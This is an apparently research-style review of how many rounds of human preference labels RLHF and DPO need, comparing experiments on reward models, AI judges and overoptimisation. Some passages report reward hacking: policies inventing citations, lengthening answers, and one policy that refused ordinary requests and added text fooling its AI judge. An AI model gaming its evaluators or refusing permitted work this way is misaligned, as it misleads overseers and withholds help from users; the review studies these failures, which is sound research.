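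The formula also assumes that distances add up, so that two steps of length 4 take the policy to a distance of 8. This is plausible if each round continues from the last policy in roughly the same direction. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes a four-round simulation with a gold reward model. Continuing from the last policy was risky, because a policy that had overoptimised in an early round often failed to recover, even with a new reward model. Restarting from the original supervised model each round was the most reliable choice, but then the steps don't add up as the formula assumes. Overoptimisation decreased over the rounds but did not disappear, and the gains began to level off after three rounds.

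### Errors that more rounds leave in place

Extra rounds affect only the $\beta$ term. Gao and colleagues link the $\alpha$ term partly to ordinary noise in the reward model, which distorts scores even on familiar responses. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus random error. A very high proxy score is then probably due in part to luck. If both parts follow a normal distribution and the error has a quarter of the variance of the true score, each extra proxy point adds only 0.8 points of true score on average. Sampling from a newer policy does not change that fraction, though more or cleaner labels might.

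New rounds also cannot correct a mistake that labellers make consistently. If people prefer confident answers because they sound right, they will probably prefer them again next round, and the new reward model will learn the same error. Gao and colleagues could not study this, because their gold model's labels were correct by definition. Their simulation may therefore make fresh labels look more useful than they are.

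People can also only compare responses that some policy has produced. If neither the starting policy nor its successors ever produce a certain kind of very good answer, people can't choose it.

### When the starting policy covers the good responses

One round can be enough if the starting policy already produces good responses often. The relevant idea is coverage, which compares how likely a response is under the policy a developer wants with how likely it is under the policy that supplied the data. In its simplest form, it is the largest value of

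$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

over all prompts and responses, and a smaller value means better coverage. Suppose the ideal policy would use a certain kind of answer 20% of the time. If the starting policy uses it 2% of the time, the ratio is 10, and 100,000 pairs will contain about 4,000 examples. If the starting policy uses it 0.001% of the time, the ratio is 20,000 and the same pairs will contain about two.

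*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that offline DPO needs a limit on this ratio for every possible policy. In its counterexample, there are three possible responses, and the starting policy produces only two. The data contains nothing about the third, so DPO can give it substantial probability while still fitting the other two well. RLHF with a bounded reward model and a KL penalty needs the limit only for policies close to the starting one, because the penalty keeps the trained policy from moving further away.

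Song and colleagues call this second method "online", but its reward model learns from one fixed set of human labels. The reward model scores the fresh responses, and no person sees them. Their result therefore supports making more use of a single round of labels, but it doesn't directly show how valuable a second round would be.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, do compare one round of labels with several. They assume that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that a policy is a simple function of known features of each response. Let $\varepsilon$ be the permitted error in the policy's parameters, $B$ the furthest the ideal parameters can lie from the starting ones, and $C$ a feature-based version of the coverage ratio. With constants, the number of features and some logarithmic factors left out, their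 result is:

- With one round from the starting policy, the hardest problems need at least $C/\varepsilon^2$ labels.
- With DPO on fresh responses each round, about $\ln(B/\varepsilon)$ rounds are enough, with a total of about $\max\left(B^2/\varepsilon^2,\; C\ln(B/\varepsilon)\right)$ labels.

With $B = 10$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $C = 20{,}000$, one round needs 2 million labels, while five rounds of 20,000 need 100,000 in total. If $C$ is 100 instead, one round needs only 10,000 labels, and the method with several rounds needs at least as many. These figures show only how the requirements scale, but they suggest that extra rounds are worthwhile mainly when the starting policy's coverage is poor.

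The advantage comes from each update improving coverage. After the first batch, the policy produces good responses more often, so the next batch contains more useful comparisons. But the guarantee requires every batch to be larger than about $C$. Splitting the 100,000 labels in the first example into 50 rounds of 2,000 would make each batch far too small.

Kim and colleagues also prove that two rounds can be enough, regardless of the starting policy's coverage. In their method, half the responses in each round come from the current policy and half from a distribution designed in advance to be as informative as possible. Computing that distribution requires known features and a separate calculation for every prompt, so the proof does not give language-model developers a two-round method they can use as is.

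When coverage is extremely poor, ordinary extra rounds do not help. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, construct a problem with only two responses, in which the starting policy almost never produces the better one. Online DPO, which here updates after every comparison, can remain well short of the best policy for up to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\exp\left(\frac{1}{8\beta}\right)$$

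comparisons, where $\beta$ is once again the KL penalty constant. At $\beta = 0.02$ this is about 260 comparisons, and at $\beta = 0.01$ it is about 134,000. Larger batches and fully offline DPO fail in the same way, because each updated policy learns only from responses that earlier policies happened to produce.

Xie and colleagues add a bonus to DPO that encourages the policy to try unfamiliar responses. Li and Yan (2025) show in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that such bonuses can still fail if people compare the wrong pairs. When one response in every pair comes from a poor starting policy, the newer policy's response nearly always wins, so the labels provide little information about which of the newer responses is best. Li and Yan instead pair responses from successive policies, and prove that the number of comparisons their method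 needs does not grow exponentially in the cases they study.

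## What happens when the number of rounds is varied in an experiment?

When the number of labels is roughly equal, models trained over several rounds have usually beaten models trained in a single round. The evidence for going beyond a handful of rounds is weaker. Only one experiment with human labellers has a published margin, and in it a model trained on continuously refreshed comparisons beat a single-round model about 64% of the time.

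An ideal experiment would vary only how often researchers update the policy that writes the responses, and keep the number of labels, the prompts and the training method the same for every model. Production records cannot isolate the effect of these updates, because each new round also adds labels. For example, Nie and colleagues' reward model was 65.2% accurate in September and 74.6% accurate in December on conversations pooled from every batch, but the December model had three more batches of labels.

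### One round against several

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues compared collecting human preferences in one round with collecting them during fine-tuning. They trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, using 60,000 labels for each model. For the offline model, people compared only the untuned GPT-2's summaries, and the team fitted one reward model. For the online model, people compared summaries from the model as it was being tuned, and the team fitted 20 reward models. After the initial batch of online labels, three quarters of the rest were due by the midpoint of fine-tuning.

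The team then compared the finished models on 1,024 posts or articles from each dataset. Three people judged each comparison, and the majority decided the winner. The online model won on 65% of news articles and, according to the paper's detailed results, 64% of Reddit posts, though the introduction gives 71% for Reddit.

Majority voting makes a preference look stronger than it is. If each labeller independently had a chance of just under 60% of preferring the online model on every post, the model would win 64% of the majority votes.

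With 1,024 items, sampling error is only about 3 points either way. Differences between training runs are a bigger worry, because human labels were too expensive for the team to repeat each run several times. On Reddit posts, the online model with 60,000 labels won only 40% of the time against an online model with 30,000. On news articles, the online model with 60,000 labels won 47% of the time against one with 15,000. More labels should not make a model worse, so luck in training can probably shift a result by 10 points or more, which is close to the size of the online advantage. The online model won on both datasets, but if the methods were equally good, that would happen by chance a quarter of the time.

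Ziegler and colleagues also measured how much each model's summaries overlapped with human-written ones. On news articles, the online model scored 28.7 and the offline model 25.6, a gap the team said might be largely noise. On Reddit posts, the scores were almost equal, at 11.2 and 11.1.

The labellers' habits also complicate the result. The online model learned to copy whole sentences from the source, doing so 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. Labellers preferred its Reddit summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time, perhaps because copied sentences are easy to check for accuracy. The team had not intended the model to copy, and blamed the difficulty of quality control during online collection for its failure to notice the problem. Labellers from the same company judged the final comparison, so the 64% partly measures how well each model suited their habits.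 The team also found that the offline model's summaries were often inaccurate.

Online collection made little or no difference on two simpler tasks, continuing a book excerpt in a positive tone or with vivid description. With 5,000 labels each, the online and offline models tied at 50% on tone, and the online model won 52% to 48% on description. Extra labels barely helped either. An offline model trained on 20,000 labels won only 52% and 53% of comparisons against one trained on 5,000, so the model had apparently learned most of what it could from the first few thousand. The team also kept these policies close to the starting model, at a KL divergence of 10 for tone and 6 for description, which would have limited how stale the labels could become.

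Despite the online model's wins, Ziegler and colleagues recommended batches for future work, partly because they could often debug an online run only by briefly switching it to offline. They had not tested batches themselves, and their main evidence that batches would work as well was an earlier study in which batched and online training of dialogue systems performed similarly in simulation.

Bai and colleagues came closer to testing one. They trained two assistants with 52 billion parameters, using identical settings and only comparisons about helpfulness. One assistant's reward model learned from about 44,000 comparisons of the starting model's responses. The other's learned from a mixture of the same size, with about 15,000 comparisons from each of three sources:

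- the starting model
- the starting model with a filter, which usually generated 16 responses and kept the one an early reward model scored highest
- policies that the team had updated roughly weekly over about five weeks

Crowdworkers who chatted with both assistants clearly preferred the one trained on the mixture. The team graphed the result as Elo ratings but did not state a margin. The mixture produced the preferred assistant even though its newer comparisons were harder to learn from. The team's final reward model agreed with labellers on 74% of held-out comparisons from the starting model, 70% from the filtered model and 67% from the weekly policies.

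The training sets were the same size, but the mixed one took more labels to build. The filter relied on a reward model trained on all the comparisons from the starting model, and the weekly policies relied on reward models trained on all the data collected by then. Across the three sources, the project collected about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons, plus others about harmlessness. A developer with only 44,000 labels would have had weaker policies to sample from and could not have assembled the same mixture.

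Two other differences may have favoured the mixture. The pool of crowdworkers changed during the project, and Bai and colleagues expected its quality had improved, so the newer labels may have been better. The prompts for policy optimisation also came partly from each assistant's own comparison data, so the two assistants were trained on different prompts. The experiment is good evidence that comparisons of newer responses make better training data, but weaker evidence that a developer gets more from a fixed budget by splitting it across rounds.

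### Separating fresh responses from extra labels

Wolf and colleagues tried to separate these effects in their four-round simulation. They trained a small policy with 410 million parameters against reward models with 70 million, using preferences from a gold reward model with 7 billion. Each round added 1,000 labelled pairs. They repeated nearly every setting eight times, so chance differences between training runs are less of a concern than in the human experiments.

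The experiment compared three ways of building the training set for each new reward model. Pooling kept every label, so the training set grew from 1,000 pairs in the first round to 4,000 in the fourth. Sampling drew pairs from all the rounds so far but kept the total constant. The third method used only the newest 1,000 pairs. In each case, the policy was restarted from the original supervised model.

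All three methods beat a single round, mainly by preventing the gold score from collapsing. The one-round policy's gold score fell below zero once its KL divergence passed about 200, while the four-round policies' scores stayed positive. The two methods that kept the training set the same size shared this benefit, so it came partly from fresh responses and not only from giving the reward model more labels.

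Pooling did best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Its lead over sampling comes from the extra labels, because both drew on all four rounds. Sampling did slightly better than using only the newest pairs, so mixing older and newer responses may help. Repeating prompts in the samples made little difference.

Even the constant-sized methods needed 4,000 labels in total, because labels from the earlier rounds were needed to train the policies that generated the later responses. Measuring the effect of splitting a fixed number of labels would also require a one-round policy trained on 4,000 comparisons of responses from the starting model. That policy would probably have overoptimised less than the one trained on 1,000, since Gao and colleagues found less overoptimisation with larger label sets. The comparison with one round therefore probably overstates what a developer would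 gain by dividing a fixed number of labels across several rounds.

When Wolf and colleagues continued from the last policy instead of restarting, the policy's average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round, because its responses had lost much of their variety. Starting each round partway between the previous starting point and the latest policy improved the score steadily, but it did not reach the level of a full restart. The gap was smaller when the reward models had 160 million parameters instead of 70 million.

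The experiment also tested combining reward models from different rounds by averaging either their scores or their parameters. With the smaller reward models, neither method did much better than using the newest reward model alone. Keeping the old labels was more useful than keeping the old reward models.

Extra rounds can also fail because the comparisons they collect are uninformative. In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) ran several rounds of DPO on Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters that they had already trained on an initial set of 10,000 examples. An existing reward model, PairRM, labelled the pairs instead of humans. When they chose pairs of responses at random, further rounds brought little or no improvement, even though each round added labels.

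The policy kept improving when they instead generated several responses and chose the pair with the closest implicit scores. DPO gives each response an implicit score based on how much more likely it has become since the start of training, so a small difference means that the model doesn't clearly favor either response. In the first round, the model's ranking matched PairRM's on only about 54–55% of these close pairs, compared with 61–63% of pairs with a large difference, so the model had more to learn from the close pairs.

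This advantage might be smaller with human labellers, because some pairs that confuse the model really are close in quality, and people label such pairs less consistently than PairRM does. Still, the random and selected pairs came from the same kind of policy, so the result shows that a weak second round may be due to a poor choice of comparisons.

### Several rounds against many

In *AIPO*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran the cleanest test of how many rounds to divide a fixed number of comparisons into. They trained Mistral 7B, an open model, with DPO and kept the total number of preference pairs constant while varying the number per round. In each round, the current policy generated new prompts and several responses to each, PairRM ranked the responses, and the policy was trained on the resulting pairs.

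Using more, smaller rounds raised peak performance and made training more stable. But beyond a certain point, smaller rounds improved results only marginally and required frequent switches between generating data and training. The team settled on 20,000 pairs per round, or about 78 updates of 256 pairs each before the policy generates new data.

These runs differed in more than the age of the responses. The prompts also came from the latest policy, and each round reset DPO's reference policy to the latest model. In the Reddit simulation by Ackermann and colleagues, moving the reference point raised the win rate by about 8 percentage points without any new labels. Some of the benefit that Shen and colleagues found may therefore come from resetting the reference rather than from fresh comparisons.

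Raw win rates can also exaggerate the benefit of additional rounds because responses grow longer. In a preliminary one-round test with 60,000 pairs, Shen and colleagues replaced responses written by other models with the policy's own, using PairRM to rank both sets. The policy's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, rose from 16.4% to 25.2%, but its average response grew from 1,623 to 2,198 characters. After a correction for length, the win rate rose only from 20.8% to 23.7%, a gain of 2.9 points instead of 8.8. Repeated rounds made the growth in length worse.

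With the pooled method, the levelling-off that Wolf and colleagues saw after three rounds occurs partly because each round adds proportionally less data. The second round doubles the training set, while the fourth enlarges it by only a third. The $\log k$ formula also predicts smaller gains from each successive round, so a four-round simulation cannot distinguish a true plateau from slow continued growth.

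Refitting the reward model without collecting new labels produces a related pattern. In a longer version of their Reddit simulation, Ackermann and colleagues varied how many times they fitted a reward model to the same comparisons, reweighting them before each new fit.

| Reward-model fits | Win rate | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.7% | – |
| 2 | 68.6% | 8.9 points |
| 3 | 71.7% | 3.1 points |
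| 4 | 74.4% | 2.7 points |
| 5 | 74.9% | 0.5 points |

The first refit produced more than half of the total gain, but each setting was run only once, and extra fits also meant longer training. Refits are not rounds of preference collection, but the result suggests that some of the early gain in multi-round experiments could come from refitting and further optimisation. Fresh labels may still help after refitting stops helping.

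Updating the reward model too often can also worsen the final results, as Ackermann and colleagues found when they replaced it after about 10,000 training samples instead of waiting longer. They suspected that the cause was the value function, the part of the reinforcement learning algorithm that predicts how much reward to expect. Its errors were large for roughly the first 20,000 samples after each reward model update, and such errors can push the policy in the wrong direction. Shorter intervals had an advantage early on, so they might suit a developer with little computing power.

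*Visualising Policy-Reward Interplay to Inform Zeroth-Order Preference Optimisation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar limit. The researchers tried refining a policy after every 5% of the dataset (20 updates in one pass) and after every 20% (5 updates). Refinement was unstable at the shorter interval, while the longer one gave the policy time to learn each round's reward. Their data was limited and an 8-billion-parameter model judged the responses, so the 20% figure is unlikely to transfer to other projects.

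### Dividing the labelling without changing the policy

Splitting labels into batches can also help developers decide which comparisons to label next. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) studied this with two existing datasets, one of Anthropic's assistant conversations and one of Reddit summaries. An AI model first labelled every pair. The team trained a reward model on those labels, used it to find pairs that the AI had probably labelled wrongly, and replaced some of the AI's labels with human ones. They then trained a new reward model on the corrected data and repeated the process.

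The responses in the datasets stayed the same, and the team did not update a policy between batches, so this counts as one round of preference collection. The experiment tests only how often to refit a reward model when choosing labels.

After four batches, the reward model was up to 4.2% more accurate than one trained with a single large batch. Dividing the data more finely brought no clear further benefit, as batches of 4% of the data (about 1,600 labels on the conversation dataset) did about as well as batches of 8% (about 3,200). Each extra batch requires more computing and another wait for the labellers, so Xu and colleagues recommend dividing the budget into about two batches.

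Their results over five batches of 4% also show diminishing returns. Accuracy on the conversation data rose from 75.0% to 82.7% after two batches and to 87.7% after five. On the Reddit data, it rose from 74.7% to 80.7% after two batches and to 83.7% after five. The first two batches used 40% of the human labels but accounted for 61% of the total gain on the conversation data and 67% on the Reddit data.

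The human labels were cleaner than those a labelling company would normally supply. The team took them from the existing datasets and reversed the 20–25% that a separate reward model disagreed with. The team reported that this correction improved the models it later trained, but the correction also removed much of the disagreement that makes real preference data hard to use. With noisier labels, the reward model might choose the next pairs less reliably when batches are small.

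### Eight rounds, thousands of updates and a tenfold gain

Asghari and colleagues tested a much wider range of update frequencies. They started from a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters and simulated human choices with a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each method could learn from up to 200,000 prompts, with one choice between two responses per prompt. They then measured the average probability, over 1,000 new prompts, that the simulated choice would favor the trained model's response over the starting model's.

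Comparing the offline method with periodic RLHF, which changes the sampling policy every 25,600 choices, comes close to the ideal experiment. After each round, periodic RLHF fits a new reward model to all the choices so far and optimises a fresh copy of the starting policy. The two methods are identical until the end of the first round, so any later advantage for periodic RLHF comes from the roughly seven rounds that follow.

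In the paper's plotted win rates, the periodic method scores well above the offline one, as do the two methods that update more often. The paper gives a numerical gain only for its most elaborate method. The periodic method was tested at only one update interval, so the results support using about eight rounds instead of one but don't show whether four would have done nearly as well. Semi-online DPO experiments vary the interval more systematically, though with automatic scoring.

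The online method updates both the reward model and the policy after every 64 choices, or up to 3,125 times. Besides adjusting its existing models instead of training new ones, it differs from the periodic method in three other ways:

- **More sampled responses.** It generates 16 responses to each prompt. The simulator judges two of them, but the policy also learns from the responses that the reward model scores highest and lowest.
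- **Additional practice.** After each labelled batch, the policy trains on another 64 prompts using only the reward model's scores.
- **An "affirmative nudge".** It adds a small positive number to every training signal.

The nudge was essential. Without it, the signal for a response is the predicted probability that it will beat its rival, minus one half. If that probability is 70%, the signal is 0.2 for that response and −0.2 for its rival. Adding an illustrative nudge of 0.05 to both changes them to 0.25 and −0.15, so training raises the probability of good responses more strongly than it lowers the probability of bad ones.

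Without the nudge, online training improved the policy for a while and then made it much worse. Asghari and colleagues could avoid the collapse by going back to an earlier version or training more slowly, but both gave weaker results. A team that only shortened its update interval to 64 labels might conclude that frequent updates were harmful, but in this experiment whether they helped depended on the training method.

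The most elaborate method, information-directed exploration, also chooses which responses to compare. It adds 100 small networks to the reward model, each making a slightly different prediction. Sixteen responses form 120 possible pairs, and the method picks the pair for which these predictions differ most. For example, when a prompt asked whether a passage was positive or negative, the method compared "positive" with "neutral" instead of two wordings of "positive", which would have given the model little information.

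This method matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000 choices while using fewer than 20,000, which is the source of the tenfold gain. By then it had made about 300 updates, while the periodic method would still have been in its first round, with no advantage over offline collection. The tenfold gain reflects the combined effect of frequent updates, the nudge, the additional responses and practice, and the choice of informative pairs, so it does not show that dividing the same labels into more rounds would make them ten times as useful.

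The projected thousandfold gain is an extrapolation. For each method, Asghari and colleagues fitted the win rate $w$ after $n$ choices with the curve

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants and a larger $b$ means that the remaining losses shrink faster. Setting the two curves equal gives the number of offline choices needed to match $n$ choices with exploration:

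$$n_{\text{offline}} = a_{\text{offline}}\left(\frac{n}{a_{\text{explore}}}\right)^{b_{\text{explore}}/b_{\text{offline}}}$$

If the ratio of the two exponents is greater than 1, the advantage of exploration grows with every additional label. The published figures equate 20,000 labels collected with exploration to 200,000 offline labels, and 1 million to 1 billion. That is a 50-fold increase in exploration labels and a 5,000-fold increase in offline labels, which implies a ratio of about 2.2.

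Small changes in this ratio greatly change the projected gain. Starting from the measured tenfold gain at 20,000 choices, a ratio of 2.0 would give a 500-fold gain at 1 million, and a ratio of 1.8 would give about 230-fold. The thousandfold projection also assumes that both curves keep their shape, and it extends the offline curve to 5,000 times the largest dataset in the experiment. Over that range, the offline policy might stop improving altogether, or the fitted curve might fail in some other way.

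Both figures also depend on the simulator, which uses one fixed set of preferences both to label the training data and to grade the final policies. The simulator also answers instantly, but this matters less for the periodic method, since a labelling company could realistically deliver 25,600 choices at a time.

### The experiments side by side

No experiment in the table completely isolates the number of rounds. The two that come closest, by Shen and colleagues and by Asghari and colleagues (with their periodic method), both used models to supply the preferences.

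| Experiment | Source of preferences | Comparison | Result | Main complication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | People | One reward-model fit or 20, with 60,000 labels | Online won 64% on Reddit and 65% on news | Large differences between training runs |
| Ziegler and colleagues, style | People | Offline or online, with 5,000 labels | Online won 50% and 52% | Little left to learn after 5,000 labels |
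| Bai and colleagues | People | About 44,000 labels from the starting model or from a mixture | Crowdworkers clearly preferred the mixture | Producing the mixture required many more labels |
| Wolf and colleagues | Gold reward model | One to four rounds of 1,000 labels | Higher scores, with smaller gains after round three | Total labels grew with the rounds |
| Yang and colleagues | PairRM | Repeated rounds with random or selected pairs | Little or no gain from random pairs, continued gains from selected ones | Total labels grew with the rounds |
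| Shen and colleagues | PairRM | Fixed total of pairs, divided more or less finely | More rounds helped, then gains became marginal | Prompts and reference policy also changed |
| Xu and colleagues | Existing human labels, corrected | One batch or several, with fixed responses | Up to 4.2% better, with no clear benefit from finer batches | No policy updates between batches |
| Asghari and colleagues, periodic | Simulator | One round or about eight, with up to 200,000 labels | Periodic did much better | Only one interval tested |
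| Asghari and colleagues, exploration | Simulator | Offline or updates every 64 labels | Matched offline with a tenth of the labels | Training method and choice of pairs also changed |

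## Can a reward model or an AI judge replace some human rounds?

After one round of human labelling, a reward model or an AI judge can supply the comparisons for hundreds of further policy updates. Models trained this way score much better on chat benchmarks than models trained offline. But the policy learns the judge's mistakes too, and more labels from the same judge will not correct them.

A human round provides responses from a newer policy and people's opinions of them. A developer can instead have an existing reward model score the new responses, without collecting new opinions. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs about $1 or more, while a frontier model's judgment costs less than a cent.

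### Hundreds of refreshes from one reward model

Lanchantin and colleagues measured how much fresh responses help when no new human labels are collected. They used two copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. They trained one copy on responses generated by the other, and at a set interval of training steps they replaced the generating copy with the current version of the trained one. Training is "online" if the generating copy is replaced at every step, "offline" if it is never replaced, and "semi-online" for any interval in between.

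For instruction following, they used 1,000 real user prompts and trained for 1,500 steps of 32 prompts each. A fixed reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored the responses to each prompt, and DPO trained the model on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. For mathematics, a program checked final answers, and each DPO pair combined a correct response with an incorrect one. They also tested group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average for its prompt.

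| Writer replaced | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained starting model | 27.3 | 27.8 | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Never (offline DPO) | 53.2 | 38.2 | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Every 100 steps | Unstable | Unstable | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Every 10 steps | 81.6 | 43.0 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Every 5 steps | 78.7 | 49.8 | – | – | – |
| Every step (online DPO) | 83.1 | 50.4 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
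| Every step (GRPO) | 75.2 | 54.3 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

The first two columns show scores on chat benchmarks where GPT-4 models judged the answers, with the AlpacaEval scores corrected for answer length. The other three show the percentage of math problems solved.

In mathematics, replacing the response-generating model every 100 steps worked as well as replacing it every step, within the margin of error. The chat results were less consistent. Replacing the model every 10 steps gave 95% of online DPO's advantage over offline DPO on AlpacaEval, but only 39% on Arena-Hard. Replacing it every 5 steps gave 85% and 95%, respectively.

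This experiment doesn't show that a few human rounds are enough. Replacing the writer every 10 steps over 1,500 steps means 150 refreshes, each after only 320 comparisons. A developer who copied that schedule with human labellers would need ten times as many rounds as CharacterFlywheel had versions. Replacing the writer every 100 steps would have needed only 15 refreshes, but the team found that interval too unstable for chat with their settings. The experiment also included no new human rounds, so it can't show how much one would have added.

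The mathematics comparison is also complicated by a difference in DPO's reference policy, which was updated along with the model that wrote the responses in the semi-online and online runs but stayed fixed in the offline run. The chat runs all used a fixed reference, but responses grew longer in the online and semi-online runs because the reward model scored longer ones higher. The team allowed for this by choosing the checkpoint with the best length-adjusted reward.

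### Iterative DPO with a proxy labeller

Open-source developers adopted this approach early because they could not afford repeated human labelling. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes how to train a reward model on public preference datasets and use it in place of labellers. The researchers ran three iterations on Llama 3 8B with 20,000 prompts each. In each iteration, the current policy generated 16 responses per prompt, the reward model ranked them, and the researchers used DPO to train the policy on the best and worst.

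The policy's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.2% after supervised fine-tuning to 31.3% after the three iterations, compared with 22.5% for a version trained with ordinary offline DPO. The recipe produced nearly a million responses, far more than people could have ranked on an academic budget.

Dong and colleagues suggest that this works because a model that judges responses usually generalises better than one that writes them. A reward model may recognise a good answer that the policy rarely produces, and training on such answers makes them more common. Asghari and colleagues found some support for this. When they updated the policy directly on simulated choices, without a reward model, it did only somewhat better than with offline training and much worse than with their full method, which uses a reward model.

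Some of the gain in iterative DPO could again come from repeated training and a newer reference policy. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a test that updated the reference policy between iterations but kept the original data. The resulting policies had lower win rates on unfamiliar prompts than policies trained on improved responses, so better data also contributed to the gain.

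The responses may not need to come from the current policy. According to Lambert, the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models released in 2025, built preference pairs by treating a 32-billion-parameter model's response as the winner and a 0.6-billion-parameter model's as the loser. This method is based on the theory that the gap in quality between the two responses matters more than which model wrote them.

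Refreshing often against a fixed judge also makes overoptimisation, or reward hacking, more likely. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) warns that fully online training is much more vulnerable to it than a few offline iterations, usually fewer than ten. Errors can also build up across iterations. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) explains that if noisy preferences distort a policy and the developer uses that policy as the next reference, the next iteration starts with the distortion.

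### What an old judge cannot add

Suppose people in the first round prefer answers that cite sources, and the reward model learns to reward citations. The policy then starts inventing them. No labeller has compared a real citation with an invented one, so the reward model scores both highly, and every refresh makes invented citations more common. A small human round at that point would include pairs in which one answer has a false citation, and labellers who checked could rate that answer lower.

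A reward model trained only on the developer's own labels can apply the preferences people have already expressed to new responses, but scoring those responses gives it no new information about what people prefer. An AI judge built from a general language model has learned from a great deal of other text, so it may detect a false citation, but it has only indirect information about what this developer's users want.

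Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisier than AI labels but less biased. More labels reduce noise but not bias. If each person has a 60% chance of choosing the better response, a majority of 101 people will choose it about 98% of the time. If an AI judge consistently prefers the worse response because it is longer, asking it 101 times won't correct the error. AI judges also tend to favour their own writing.

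Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *LLMAdBench* (2026) is a benchmark of human preferences about advertising in chatbot answers. On this benchmark, a majority vote among eight AI judges with no training on the task was less accurate than a single 8-billion-parameter judge trained on human preferences.

### How often do AI judges agree with people?

AI judges agree with people most when the question is specific. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people and an AI judge decided whether responses violated stated criteria. The judge agreed with the people 86.7% of the time, nearly as often as the people agreed with one another (88.9%). Such a judge could probably take over much of the labelling for that task.

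Overall preferences are harder for AI judges to match. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compares AI judges with panels of three experts on 100 samples. The best judge, GPT-5-Thinking, agreed with the experts' majority on 75.3% of overall preferences. A vote among three AI judges reached 69.2%, but the difference may be due to chance because the sample was so small.

*AltRA-Test* (2026) covers a much wider range of tasks. Its test replaces one human annotator with an AI judge and checks that agreement within the panel does not fall by more than a small margin. Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, or about 35%. In most of the passing cases, agreement held steady or rose, so a good AI judge can be better than another person from the same pool. But a developer still needs some human labels to test whether this is true for a new task.

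Agreement also depends on how carefully people label. If two labellers often disagree, a judge can agree with them as often as they agree with each other and still not be much use.

Imperfect labels can still train a good policy. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) describes replacing the original labels in a preference dataset with ones predicted from a model's internal activations. When the team used IPO, a relative of DPO, human evaluators preferred the resulting policy to one trained on 50,000 original labels. With DPO, which is more sensitive to wrong labels, the policy trained on predicted labels did worse than the one trained on the originals.

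### Accurate judges that fail in training

A judge with high agreement on a fixed test set may become unreliable once a policy starts optimising against it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, in place of human labellers. They trained smaller judges (1.7 to 14 billion parameters) on its scores, trained policies against those judges, and had gpt-oss-120b grade the results.

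Some judges gave a score immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first. Every policy trained against an immediate judge eventually overoptimised. Larger judges only delayed overoptimisation, and neither a KL penalty nor a list of criteria written by gpt-oss-120b for each prompt prevented it.

The static test did not distinguish between two of the reasoning judges that led to different results in training. Both scored about 86 for agreement with gpt-oss-120b, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. Policies trained against the judge that had learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning kept improving when gpt-oss-120b scored them, while policies trained against the judge that had learned only from gpt-oss-120b's scores overoptimised.

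Even the most successful policy got its high scores by fooling the judge. When the researchers read its responses, they found that it refused ordinary requests and added text that led the judge to rate the refusal as correct. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, this 8-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

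The strategy appeared consistently in the more than 100 responses the team inspected, so a very small human round would have exposed it. The result is also a reason to be cautious about the chat scores of Lanchantin and colleagues, which came from AI judges too. They reported longer responses but no such deception, though they did not design their runs to detect it.

In the 2025 work on sampling quality in DPO, however, scores on mathematics, general knowledge and truthfulness stayed largely stable over several iterations against one reward model. Those tests would detect a general loss of ability, but they might miss a policy that had learned to get high scores from the reward model without giving better answers.

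### Refreshing the judge with small human batches

A developer could let an AI judge label most responses and use people to find and correct its errors. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built a reward model this way over eight iterations in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. People carefully labelled a small "gold" set, and the team looked for pairs that the current reward model got wrong. The team then selected similar pairs from a large pool and had AI models label them, giving the models relevant human-labelled examples in the prompt.

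The team measured each part's contribution in the first iteration, using average scores on reward-model benchmarks. AI labelling alone raised the starting reward model's score by 0.1 points, while human labelling raised it by 2.3. Putting human-labelled examples in the AI judges' instructions raised the score by 0.9 points more than AI labelling alone. A modest number of human labels can therefore make many AI labels more useful.

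The quality of the human work mattered as much as its source. In a separate test, labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the reward model by 0.4 points, compared with 3.2 points when people also had detailed guidelines, search engines and AI assistants to check answers. For a small human batch, careful checking may be a better use of money than more labels.

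However, the responses came from public datasets and no policy changed between iterations. Like RLTHF, which split its human labels into batches, the project shows how to improve a reward model within one round of preference collection. It does not test whether eight small batches of human labels would keep a judge reliable while a policy is optimised against it.

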